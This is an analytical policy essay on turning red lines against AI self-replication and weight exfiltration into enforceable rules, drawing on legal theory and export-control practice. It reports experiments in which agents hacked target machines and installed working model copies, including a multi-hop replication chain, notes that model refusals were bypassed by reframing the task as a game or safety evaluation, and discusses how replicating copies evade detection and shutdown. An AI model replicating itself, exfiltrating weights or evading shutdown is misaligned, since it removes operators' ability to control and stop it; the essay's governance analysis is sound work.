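# Drawing enforceable red lines for AI agents when dangerous actions are also routine work

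## What a red line for AI agents is, and what it is meant to stop

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that is meant to hold without exception. Scientists and campaigners have been urging governments to adopt such limits since at least 2024. The two limits proposed most often for AI agents are that an agent must not copy itself and that it must not move a model's weights out of the place where the developer keeps them. Both are hard to turn into enforceable rules because an agent would break them by copying files, renting servers and starting programs, and ordinary software work consists largely of the same steps.

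### Agents, weights and copies

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers, called weights, which training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough of the right chips can run the model. This takes a serving program, which loads the weights onto the chips, feeds the model text and collects the output. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself through tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account. Another layer of software, often called a scaffold, connects the model to those tools. The scaffold gives the model the task, then executes each command the model writes and returns the result, until the model reports that it has finished.

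Copying an agent can mean two different things. The agent, or a person, can copy the weights to a second machine and run the whole system there, independently of the developer. Or they can copy only the scaffold, a small set of files that connects over the internet to the same weights on the developer's servers. The developer can cut off a copied scaffold by closing an account, but this would not stop a system running on copied weights.

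Autonomous replication means that an agent sets up another working copy of itself without a person directing the steps. Exfiltration means moving weights or other protected data out of the systems where their owner allows them to be. Either can happen without the other. If a person steals a model's weights, that is exfiltration, but no agent has replicated. An agent that starts a second copy of itself on another machine in the same data centre has replicated, but its weights are still on systems where their owner allows them to be.

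People worry about an agent that copies itself and evades shutdown. To stop an agent, an operator ends its running processes, revokes its passwords and keys, and closes its accounts with cloud providers. The operator must therefore know everywhere the agent is running. If an unknown copy can pay for its own computing and copy itself again, finding one instance does little to stop the agent. In March 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors argued in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* that self-replication undermines human control and can amplify harm, especially when a system evades shutdown.

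At a closed meeting in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries made the same link, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. They grouped attempts at self-replication with attempts to avoid shutdown, as conduct that treats human intervention as an obstacle. One remedy they discussed was to deny advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services. But they recognized that a capable model might find a backdoor in its hosting environment or persuade a person to get it what it needs. A general ban on access would also stop a great deal of unobjectionable work, because an agent needs a cloud account to put a website online or enlarge a database.

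None of this shows that a runaway copy is likely. The agent would have to reach the weights, copy them out, find and pay for chips to run them on, and stay hidden. Experiments on self-replication have so far tested some of these steps under laboratory conditions. But the harm from a runaway copy would be hard to reverse, so the proposals include a red line rather than relying only on compensation afterwards.

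### Ability, behaviour and use

People use "red line" to mean a limit on capabilities, behaviours or use cases, and The Future Society names all three. These kinds of limit lead to different rules when applied to replication.

A capability limit forbids a developer to build or release a model that could copy itself if it tried. Evaluators can check for this ability before release, and a model can breach the limit without ever having copied itself. A behaviour limit allows the ability but forbids the act, so a breach happens at a particular time on particular machines, and somebody has to notice it. A use limit forbids people to direct an AI system to spread copies of itself. The law can enforce this much as it enforces limits on other human conduct, by punishing those who break it. Russell and his co-authors, who divide red lines into uses and behaviours only, expect limits on uses to be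 enforced mainly through penalties after the fact, whereas limits on behaviours may also call for design requirements before a system goes into service.

The best-known texts mix limits on what a system can do with limits on what it does. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its first red line rules out any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". "Able to" describes a capability, but approval applies to acts, because an engineer's decision to approve or refuse copying doesn't change whether a model can copy files.

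The sentence can be read in at least two ways. If it limits an agent's skill, it rules out any agent good enough at deploying software to deploy itself, including many that people now use to deploy software. If it limits the whole system, including permissions, developers must ensure that the agent cannot copy itself until a person allows it. The second reading is much more sensible and probably closer to what the signatories meant, but it makes the red line mainly a requirement for access controls rather than for the model.

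The word "assistance" also causes a problem. If an engineer approves a set-up in which an agent starts more copies of itself whenever traffic rises, the agent has explicit approval but no human assistance, so it has crossed the line as literally written. The statement also counts creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as copying, so it covers agents that help to train their successors. Participants in the London meeting said that AI-driven improvement of AI had already begun and that any threshold for it would look arbitrary.

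The other Beijing lines vary in the same way. The power-seeking line forbids actions, the weapons line forbids an effect (substantially increasing someone's ability to design weapons), and the cyberattack line forbids an ability but adds a threshold of serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The signatories called their list non-exhaustive and asked for methods to operationalise it. They were opening a negotiation, and their statement was too short to be as precise as a treaty.

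The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN in September 2025, still blurs what AI systems do with what they can do. It defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", but then explains behaviours as what AI systems "can do". Its example on replication would ban systems "capable of" replicating without explicit human authorisation. The organisers say they endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

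### What makes a good red line

Russell and his co-authors ask for three properties in a red line. It should be clear, with the prohibited behaviour well defined and measurable. Violations should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that they are severe harms and plainly go against what society accepts. The line should also be universal, so that it will "apply consistently across contexts, geographies and times". They also want compliance to be demanding enough to push safety engineering well beyond filtering a model's outputs.

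They admit that not all of their own examples pass. They note that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. They raise no such doubt about replication, but they give two versions of that red line. In the introduction they write "unauthorized self-replication", while in the list of examples they leave out "unauthorized" and say that AI systems should never autonomously create copies of themselves.

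Without that adjective, the line is universal, but a breach is no longer obviously unacceptable, because starting a second copy to share a heavy workload harms nobody. Adding the adjective makes every breach look like something a reasonable person would want to stop, but the line then depends on who gave permission, for which machines, and whether they had the right to give it. A rule that depends on context no longer seems universal. This tension is central to the subject, and it also applies to exfiltration, since the same transfer of the same file can be a backup or a theft depending on the circumstances.

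*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that self-replication "might be more amenable to a clear, technical definition" than power-seeking, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes, whereas benign and malign power-seeking are difficult to tell apart. This is only partly right, because although copying a file and starting a program are identifiable, the essay defines the forbidden act as copying "without human approval", and the copying itself doesn't show whether anyone approved it. The essay's suggested method is more useful than its example. Drafters would set one boundary inside which conduct is definitely acceptable and another beyond which it is definitely unacceptable, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them.

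### Rules, standards and four tests

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ in when the law's content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as in a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because drivers must guess what a court will think and the court must work it out each time. Writing a rule is therefore usually worth the extra work when the same conduct recurs very often.

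Kaplow also warned against confusing this with the difference between simple and complex law. A rule can have many conditions and still be a rule, provided that someone settled them in advance. This partly eases the tension over universality. The law of theft forbids taking property without the owner's consent. Consent depends on context, yet nobody thinks the prohibition lapses in some places or for some people. "No agent may copy weights to a machine outside its operator's registered list" could likewise bind every agent everywhere, even though whether a given copy breaks it depends on the list. Such a rule needs a condition that somebody can write down beforehand and somebody else can check.

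As a red line, "No agent may replicate dangerously" is a standard, and a judgement delivered afterwards does little good if the harm is irreversible. The standard would also leave an agent that starts copies of itself many times a day, and the engineers responsible for it, guessing whether each copy is allowed. But new technology can make a detailed rule obsolete, and people can design around it. Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards concerns when the law gets its content, not when it is enforced. Police enforce a speed limit, which is a rule, after a driver has broken it, and a regulator could apply a vague standard before release by refusing a licence.

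The bluntest option is a task-type rule, which forbids a kind of action whoever does it, wherever and for whatever purpose. The alternatives add a test that separates the dangerous case from the routine one:

- A context test asks where the action took place and whether someone entitled to allow it had done so.
- An intent test asks what the actor was trying to bring about, or knew would follow.
- A scale test asks how much the actor did, for example how many copies it made.
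- An end-use test asks what the recipient will use the transferred thing for, and who the recipient is.

Drafters can combine these, and can write each one as a rule ("more than ten copies") or as a standard ("an excessive number of copies"). Export control and biosecurity oversight have used versions of them for decades, because both fields deal with dual-use things, which have legitimate and seriously harmful uses.

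### Where the politics stand in December 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers said governments could meet that deadline with a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or with a joint ministerial statement that launched talks on a binding treaty. Less than four weeks remain, and governments have reached no such agreement.

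On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers, none of them from the United States or China, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". The text contains no red lines and does not mention replication. Three days later, the Global Call's organisers and other groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which recalled the deadline and urged governments to open negotiations on thresholds. Its main demand was a limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. The Beijing scientists had addressed self-copying and self-improvement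 in the same sentence, but campaigners now press harder on self-improvement.

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories set no shared risk limits. In the full text, published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". That qualification leaves out the one case that a red line on replication exists for, though it is reasonable for most purposes. A copy running on someone else's servers under an account nobody knows about is by definition outside the developer's control.

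In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risk with credible, independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a one-year timetable, so even the framework would come almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

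## Why forbidden copying and routine copying look the same

To set up a working copy of itself, an agent has to get access to a machine, move its weights onto it, start a serving program and keep that program running. Companies that run AI models do all four every day, and their engineers increasingly hand the work to agents.

### Ordinary jobs, step by step

| Step | Everyday job that includes it | What it leaves in a log |
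|---|---|---|
| Get a machine | Renting a server because a service has become busy | An order to a cloud provider, then a charge |
| Move the weights | Putting a model into service on new hardware | A very large file transfer |
| Start a server | Installing a model and sending it a test question | A new serving program and busy chips |
| Keep it running | Protecting a service against crashes | Automatic restarts and regular payments |

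Operators want any important service to keep running, but people fear that same persistence most in a runaway agent. If one machine in a hospital's record system fails, the system should restart automatically on another. The same setup makes an unwanted agent hard to stop, because ending one process starts a replacement. The software that handles restarts treats a deliberate shutdown like a crash unless someone has configured it otherwise.

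Moving weights out of their usual place is just as common. A backup stores a second copy elsewhere, preferably under a separate account, so that an intruder who takes over the first account cannot destroy both copies. A migration moves the files to a new provider and then deletes the originals. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. On the network, each of these looks like a theft. The separate account makes a rule especially hard to draft, because a careful engineer and a thief would both choose one to keep the copy out of reach of whoever controls the first account.

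Open releases also make it possible for an agent to cross one of the two red lines without crossing the other. An agent that runs on published weights can download them from the public site onto any machine it controls. It has then replicated without taking anything out of a protected place, and better security at the developer's data centre would not have prevented it.

### What agents can already do

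Researchers first measured the skills separately. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covered obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying them onto new hardware and persisting there. On 15 of its 20 task families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. RepliBench did not test the whole process from beginning to end. Pan and colleagues did so the same year, and an open-weight model succeeded in 70% of runs, though they had given it access to the second machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts both results and describes an experiment in which the model was not given that access.

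Their team, at the non-profit Palisade Research, set up two containers, which behave like separate computers, and connected them by a private network. The first held an agent, a set of weights and a scaffold. The second ran a website with a deliberate security hole. A prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and install a working model and scaffold on the second machine. Nobody helped after that. The team counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, with open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These are some of the results on the first target:

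| Model | Refused | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 |

The last two columns exclude runs in which the model refused. OpenAI's models also improved, from no working copies in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Because success rates rose so steeply within a year, agents in December can probably do at least this well.

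The Claude rows show that later models improved at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine and fixing whatever went wrong, a skill customers pay for. All three models broke in almost every time they tried. Opus 4 then usually failed to copy the weights across, and Opus 4.5 usually started a server but rarely got a response from it. Opus 4.6 finished the job in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse. The targets were easy, so the break-in would matter more against a well-defended company. Still, a developer who wanted Opus 4.6 to be unable to do this would have had to make it worse at ordinary deployment.

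In one run, the team also let the agent continue after the first copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, put Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and gave it one prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and scaffold, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which then did the same to the third machine. The chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different security hole each time. The researchers ended it while the last copy was still working. This was a single successful chain, and copying was less reliable in repeated trials. In trials that started from machines an agent had set up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9% of the runs where it didn't refuse at the second hop and 6% at the third.

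Air and colleagues removed several obstacles that an agent would face outside the experiment. Each target had one vulnerability and no firewall or intrusion detection, and its login details were easy to find once the agent was inside. The prompts named the target, and every target had chips powerful enough to run the model. They think that finding such machines on the open internet is likely to be the main bottleneck.

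They had told the agents to replicate, so they were also measuring ability rather than inclination. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have seen models attempt replication in situations the researchers designed to provoke it, including one in which models under operational pressure controlled a cluster of servers.

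Claude and GPT models run only on servers their developers control, so in the experiment these agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen instead. The most successful agent in the study therefore would not have broken a rule against copying itself. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent did not copy Qwen's weights from the first machine either, because it worked out that it could download them from Hugging Face. A rule against installing any capable model without permission could close this gap, but it would also cover much of the work companies use agents for.

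### What would look wrong

Air and colleagues list the traces that a replicating agent leaves: large file transfers, unusual chip use, new serving programs and network scans. They explain that a defender might not notice these, partly because large transfers and new model servers are routine wherever people work with AI. The agents in their experiments moved about 119 gigabytes of weights by several methods and set up each copy a little differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report they cite by the security firm Mandiant.

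Only the break-in and the scanning before it would look suspicious on their own, and a company's security testers do both as part of their job. Agents in the experiment had to break in because they had no other way to get a machine. An agent that already has a cloud account and a budget can order one. The log would then show a normal order, transfer and server. An investigator would have to compare the log with another record to discover that no engineer had asked for the server and that it was missing from the company's inventory.

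The agents' own judgement of what was forbidden was a poor substitute for such a record. The team presented the same request, with the same steps, in seven ways: neutrally, as a hacking game, as a benchmark, as a penetration test (a hired break-in that looks for weaknesses), as a red-team exercise, as research and as a safety evaluation. Qwen models often refused on the grounds that the access was unauthorised, but the researchers could get past the refusals by presenting the task as a game or a safety evaluation. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests, and when it went ahead it succeeded a third of the time. A model that sees only the prompt has little besides the description in it to judge by, and anyone can describe a task as an authorised test.

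### Why thresholds on ability lost their force

AI developers once used replication as a warning line in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Air and colleagues trace the later changes. In version 2.0, in 2024, Anthropic made replication a checkpoint that did not by itself require ASL-3, and in version 3.0, in 2026, it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a "tracked" to a "research" category in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, after which the ability no longer held up a release.

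The companies may have had several reasons, but one problem with such a trigger follows from the Palisade results. A trigger is useful if it separates models that need stronger safeguards from those that do not. Once any good coding model can order a server and install software on it, a threshold based on that skill alone covers every good coding model. The developer must then apply the safeguards to everything it sells, raise the threshold, or stop using it.

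The forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, from early 2026, gives a less charitable account. It argues that AI passed the replication line while people were still disputing what counted as replication. It cites Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" for autonomy, so that these could no longer rule out a higher risk level. The post overstates this evidence, because a saturated test leaves the question open and the tests concerned autonomy in general rather than replication. But its complaint about definitions is fair. The post also argues that drawing more lines without enforcement only gets people used to seeing them crossed.

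Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines the author had cited, replied that nobody abolishes criminal law because someone has committed a murder. He understands a red line as something a person must not do, such as releasing a model that violates a safety specification. The analogy works well for limits on conduct but less well for a threshold on a general skill, because a developer can cross that threshold merely by training a model that is better at its job.

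The problem arises more sharply with red lines for AI that automates AI research, as opposed to AI that replicates itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Participants disagreed about whether such red lines were a good idea. One of them, a forecasting researcher at a non-profit, said: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A regulator can check a benchmark score, but what people fear is autonomous self-improvement, which nobody knows quite how to measure. Another participant pointed out that even a compiler optimisation, a routine way of making programs run faster, could count as self-improvement.

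The replication tests show the same drift. The criterion "the new copy answers a request" is clear, and Air and colleagues could apply it hundreds of times. But it doesn't measure whether the copy could pay for its computing, hide from its owner or survive an attempt to shut it down. A regulator who used it as a threshold would miss a model that was bad at installing servers but good at persuading a person to do it.

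I'm not the first to notice that crude lines have advantages, too.

A former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that a red line is "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Everyone can see what it requires, and nobody has to trust an official's discretion. Others objected that verification would be a nightmare, or that a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. The sample was small and not random (182 researchers received invitations), so the split is weak evidence of how common each view is. The forecaster's argument doesn't depend on how many people agree with it, but it is strongest against thresholds on skill. Adding a condition, such as the registered list of machines, can make a line more concrete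 and bring it closer to the danger.

### A list of dangerous traits in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, lists dangerous abilities without such conditions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or take away its power. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, developers would also have to stop work on advanced systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations.

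The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is the part critics have focused on. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. If the sponsors are right, their bill would outlaw products already in use.

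Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more of the traits: deceiving humans, modifying the AI's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Self-modification is the closest of these to replication and has the same weakness, because read broadly it covers a coding agent that installs a new tool for itself or rewrites its own standing instructions.

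The sponsors have a serious case. Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Casar said that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said "we shouldn’t be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the sponsors also pointed to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

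Someone persuaded by all this could accept that the list covers today's systems and say that it should. That position is coherent but hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The sponsors need a list that separates the systems they want to stop from those they are content to leave alone, and the traits that Reason and Roll Call describe don't do that. Developers would want to know whether the bill covered their products, since penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases. Adding "able to copy itself" to the list would not separate the systems either, because Opus 4.6 could already do everything the skill requires except reach its own weights.

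### Five test cases

If red lines shouldn't limit what agents are able to do, the alternative is to limit what they actually do. Five invented cases show how many distinctions such a rule has to make. In each case, a company runs its own model as an agent on its own servers.

- Case A: The agent answers customers' questions. When traffic rises, it starts more copies of itself in its own cluster, a group of servers that the company manages together.
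- Case B: The agent copies the model's weights every night to another account of the same company, following a standing script that an engineer has approved.
- Case C: The agent starts a new agent on the company's servers without asking anyone.
- Case D: During a security test that the company has authorised, the agent breaks into an outsider's machine and starts a copy of itself there.
- Case E: The agent rents a server from an outside provider and starts a copy there that appears on nobody's list.

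Few people would object to A or B. E is the runaway copy that the red line is meant to prevent.

C is harder. The agent may only have wanted help with a long task, and the new copy is still on machines that the company can switch off. But Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn of "unauthorised internal deployment", in which agents use computing power meant for experiments to do dangerous research or replicate onto new machines. They want developers to have tools that detect serious misuse of this kind, but its first step could look just like C from the outside. They also note that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, so it is hard to say what the agent in C should have asked for, and from whom.

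Whether D is routine or forbidden depends on facts that the description leaves out. The company can authorise its own agent to run a test, but not to use someone else's machine. If the machine's owner hired the company to attack it, this is a normal penetration test with an unusual payload, but if the owner knew nothing about it, it is a break-in.

A task-type rule ignores all of these differences. For example, the rule "no agent may copy its own weights or start another copy of itself" prohibits all five cases, including the nightly backup as well as the hidden server. Removing the words about weights would permit B, but the rule would still prohibit both A and E. A drafter might instead forbid agents to break into machines, the one step that looks wrong in a log. This would prohibit D, including the version in which the outsider had paid for the test, but allow E, where the agent rented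 a server.

The strongest argument for the blunt rule is that companies could tolerate it by leaving all copying to people or conventional software. Conventional software already adds servers when traffic rises and makes backups on a schedule. A and B would then be unnecessary, and an inspector who found any agent making copies would know that something was wrong. This might be a sensible policy for a company with a few agents in narrow roles.

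The rule is hard to apply as a universal prohibition because agents now write and maintain the conventional software too. Suppose a scaling program keeps four copies of an agent running, and the agent, while fixing a slow service, changes the four in the settings file to an eight. Within minutes, the program starts four more copies. The agent only edited one character and the program did the copying, so the rule doesn't settle which of them is responsible for the new copies.

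## Export control lists: defining the dangerous item by its features

Export control officials start with the item leaving the country, so they rarely need to determine who performed an act. A control list describes items by their technical features, and anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad must find out whether the shipment needs a licence. An item stays on the list even if the exporter is honest and the order is harmless.

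### From an international list to a single valve

The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agree on one such list by consensus. The arrangement isn't a treaty, so each state writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The American version is the Commerce Control List. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, traces the Commerce Department's authority over the list to a 2018 statute. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and also draws on the lists of other groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

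In its official definitions, BIS uses entry 2A226 as an example. The first 2 stands for materials processing, the A for equipment, and the next 2 for nuclear non-proliferation, which is the reason for the control. The entry covers valves with all of these features:

- a nominal size of 5 mm or more
- a bellows seal
- a body wholly made of, or lined with, aluminium, an aluminium alloy, nickel, or a nickel alloy containing more than 60% nickel by weight

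Enrichment plants need valves lined with nickel or aluminium because these metals resist the corrosive uranium gas in their pipes. Suppose a manufacturer sells an 8 mm valve with a bellows seal and a lining of 65% nickel alloy. The control list entry covers it whether the customer enriches uranium or makes chlorine. If the manufacturer switches to an alloy with 58% nickel, or shrinks the valve to 4 mm, the entry no longer applies. For a covered valve, the exporter then looks up the reason for control and the destination country on a chart. Officials consider the buyer and the purpose only if the chart shows that a licence is required.

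Anyone with a ruler and a materials certificate would classify the valve the same way, and an exporter who is unsure can ask BIS. It will answer either that an entry describes the item or that none does, in which case the item is "EAR99". EAR99 items usually ship without a licence, unless a catch-all control applies because of a dangerous use or user.

The valve entry is as clear and measurable as Russell and his co-authors could want, but it isn't a red line, since nobody thinks exporting a nickel valve is wrong in itself. The entry defines when exporters must ask permission, and it can cover many harmless sales because officials can approve them.

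### "Specially designed"

Entry 2A226 lists only features of the valve itself. Other entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed product, and measuring a part doesn't reveal its maker's intent. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe the current definition of "specially designed", in force since October 2013, as a "catch-and-release construct".

The definition first catches an item if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function described in the list entry. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed product, including every rivet on a military aircraft.

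BIS uses a garage door opener to explain "peculiarly responsible". One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so somebody could wire one to a charge. But the entry doesn't cover it, because its range and coding are only good enough for a garage. The entry would cover a transmitter with a longer range, stronger coding and signals specific to blasting caps.

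Campaigners for AI red lines have tended to use "capable of", which is much wider than "specially designed". In its missile entries, BIS defines "capable of" as suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has adapted the item for it, so any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" working in a guidance system. The Global Call's example of a ban on systems "capable of" replicating would likewise cover any good coding agent. "Specially designed to replicate" would exclude those agents, but it would also exclude Opus 4.6, which usually succeeded in the Palisade tests even though nobody designed it to replicate.

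After the catch come the releases. A part, accessory or piece of software needs only one of them to go free:

| Ground for release | What the exporter relies on |
|---|---|
| It is a screw, washer, spring or other minor part named in the definition | The part itself |
| The government has already classified it outside the entry | An official ruling |
| It matches a part used in an uncontrolled product that is or was in production | A comparison with that product |
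| Its developer knew that it would also serve uncontrolled products | Documents from the time of development |
| Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind | Documents from the time of development |

The third ground for exemption requires a close match. BIS gives the example of a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft already in production. The pump is exempt if an engineer reshapes it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if the engineer also strengthens it to pump at a higher pressure. A part's history doesn't matter under this ground, so even a part originally developed for a weapon is exempt once it is used in ordinary products.

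The last two grounds for release depend entirely on the part's history. To use them, the exporter must produce documents from the development phase, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. The rule therefore relies on records of a part's purpose as well as its features. Of two identical new parts, one could need a licence because its maker had thrown away the marketing plan. The date matters because an engineer who wrote a design brief years ago was probably not trying to justify this week's shipment.

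Something similar could work for agents. An engineer's request for a backup, dated before the agent made the copy, would help distinguish Case B, the approved nightly backup, from Case E, the copy on a rented server that is on nobody's list. But agents increasingly write the paperwork as well as the code, and the request would be weak evidence if the agent could have created or backdated it.

The release for products already in ordinary use would be a serious mistake if applied to ways of copying an agent. It would exempt the copy in Case E, because the agent there uses the same tools as everyone else. The release makes sense for pumps because there is little point in licensing a part that any airline can buy.

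### The intrusion software case

Companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold surveillance software to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. In response, the Wassenaar states added controls relating to "intrusion software" in December 2013. Such software has no size or alloy to measure, so they defined it by what it does.

To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. Notes to the definition excluded some familiar tools, including debuggers and software for tracking lost devices.

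The new entries listed the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not list intrusion software itself, so the controls did not apply to a traveller just because their phone was infected. "Technology" in export law means information, including information shared in a conversation or an email.

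In May 2015 BIS proposed to put these entries into American law, with a licence requirement for every destination except Canada and almost no exceptions. It received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Security researchers said the text described their daily work. Someone who finds a flaw usually writes an exploit, a short program that proves the flaw is real by getting past a protection and making the device run outside instructions. Penetration testers use software that generates and delivers exploits. A researcher who explains an exploit to a software company abroad, so that the company can fix the flaw, is sharing information on how to develop intrusion software. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences.

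Researchers normally report a flaw to the company privately, because publishing it before there is a fix also reveals it to attackers. The proposal's exemption for published information could have discouraged this practice, because researchers might have had to wait for a licence to report a flaw privately but needed none to publish it.

BIS didn't implement the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The changes agreed in December 2017 narrowed the broad words "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". They also removed vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology, and exempted certain tools for delivering software updates that a system's owner or administrator has authorised.

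In the current American text, BIS defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information and why it is shared. The same email about a flaw is exempt if it goes to the company that maintains the software, but not if it goes to a broker who sells exploits to spies. An investigator can find out fairly easily whether the recipient maintains the software, but would have more trouble proving the sender's purpose.

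BIS finally issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows most transactions without an individual application, but it excludes embargoed countries and many government customers elsewhere. Its definition of "more sensitive government end users" has 17 categories, ranging from intelligence agencies and police to prisons and port authorities. The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

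The revision narrowed some of the verbs but still defined the item by its functions. An exploit performs the same functions whether a defender or a criminal writes it, so the rules relied mostly on exemptions for particular purposes and recipients to separate the two. Eight years passed between the first definition and an American rule that the industry could accept. The 2015 proposal never took effect, so it's hard to know how sensibly officials would have applied it. But even well-meaning licensing officials could have delayed an urgent fix, and researchers had reason not to rely on their discretion when the text covered the researchers' work.

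For an AI agent, "installs a model on another machine and starts it" is also a functional definition. It describes an engineer routinely deploying a model as accurately as it describes a model copying itself without authorization.

### Putting AI weights on the list

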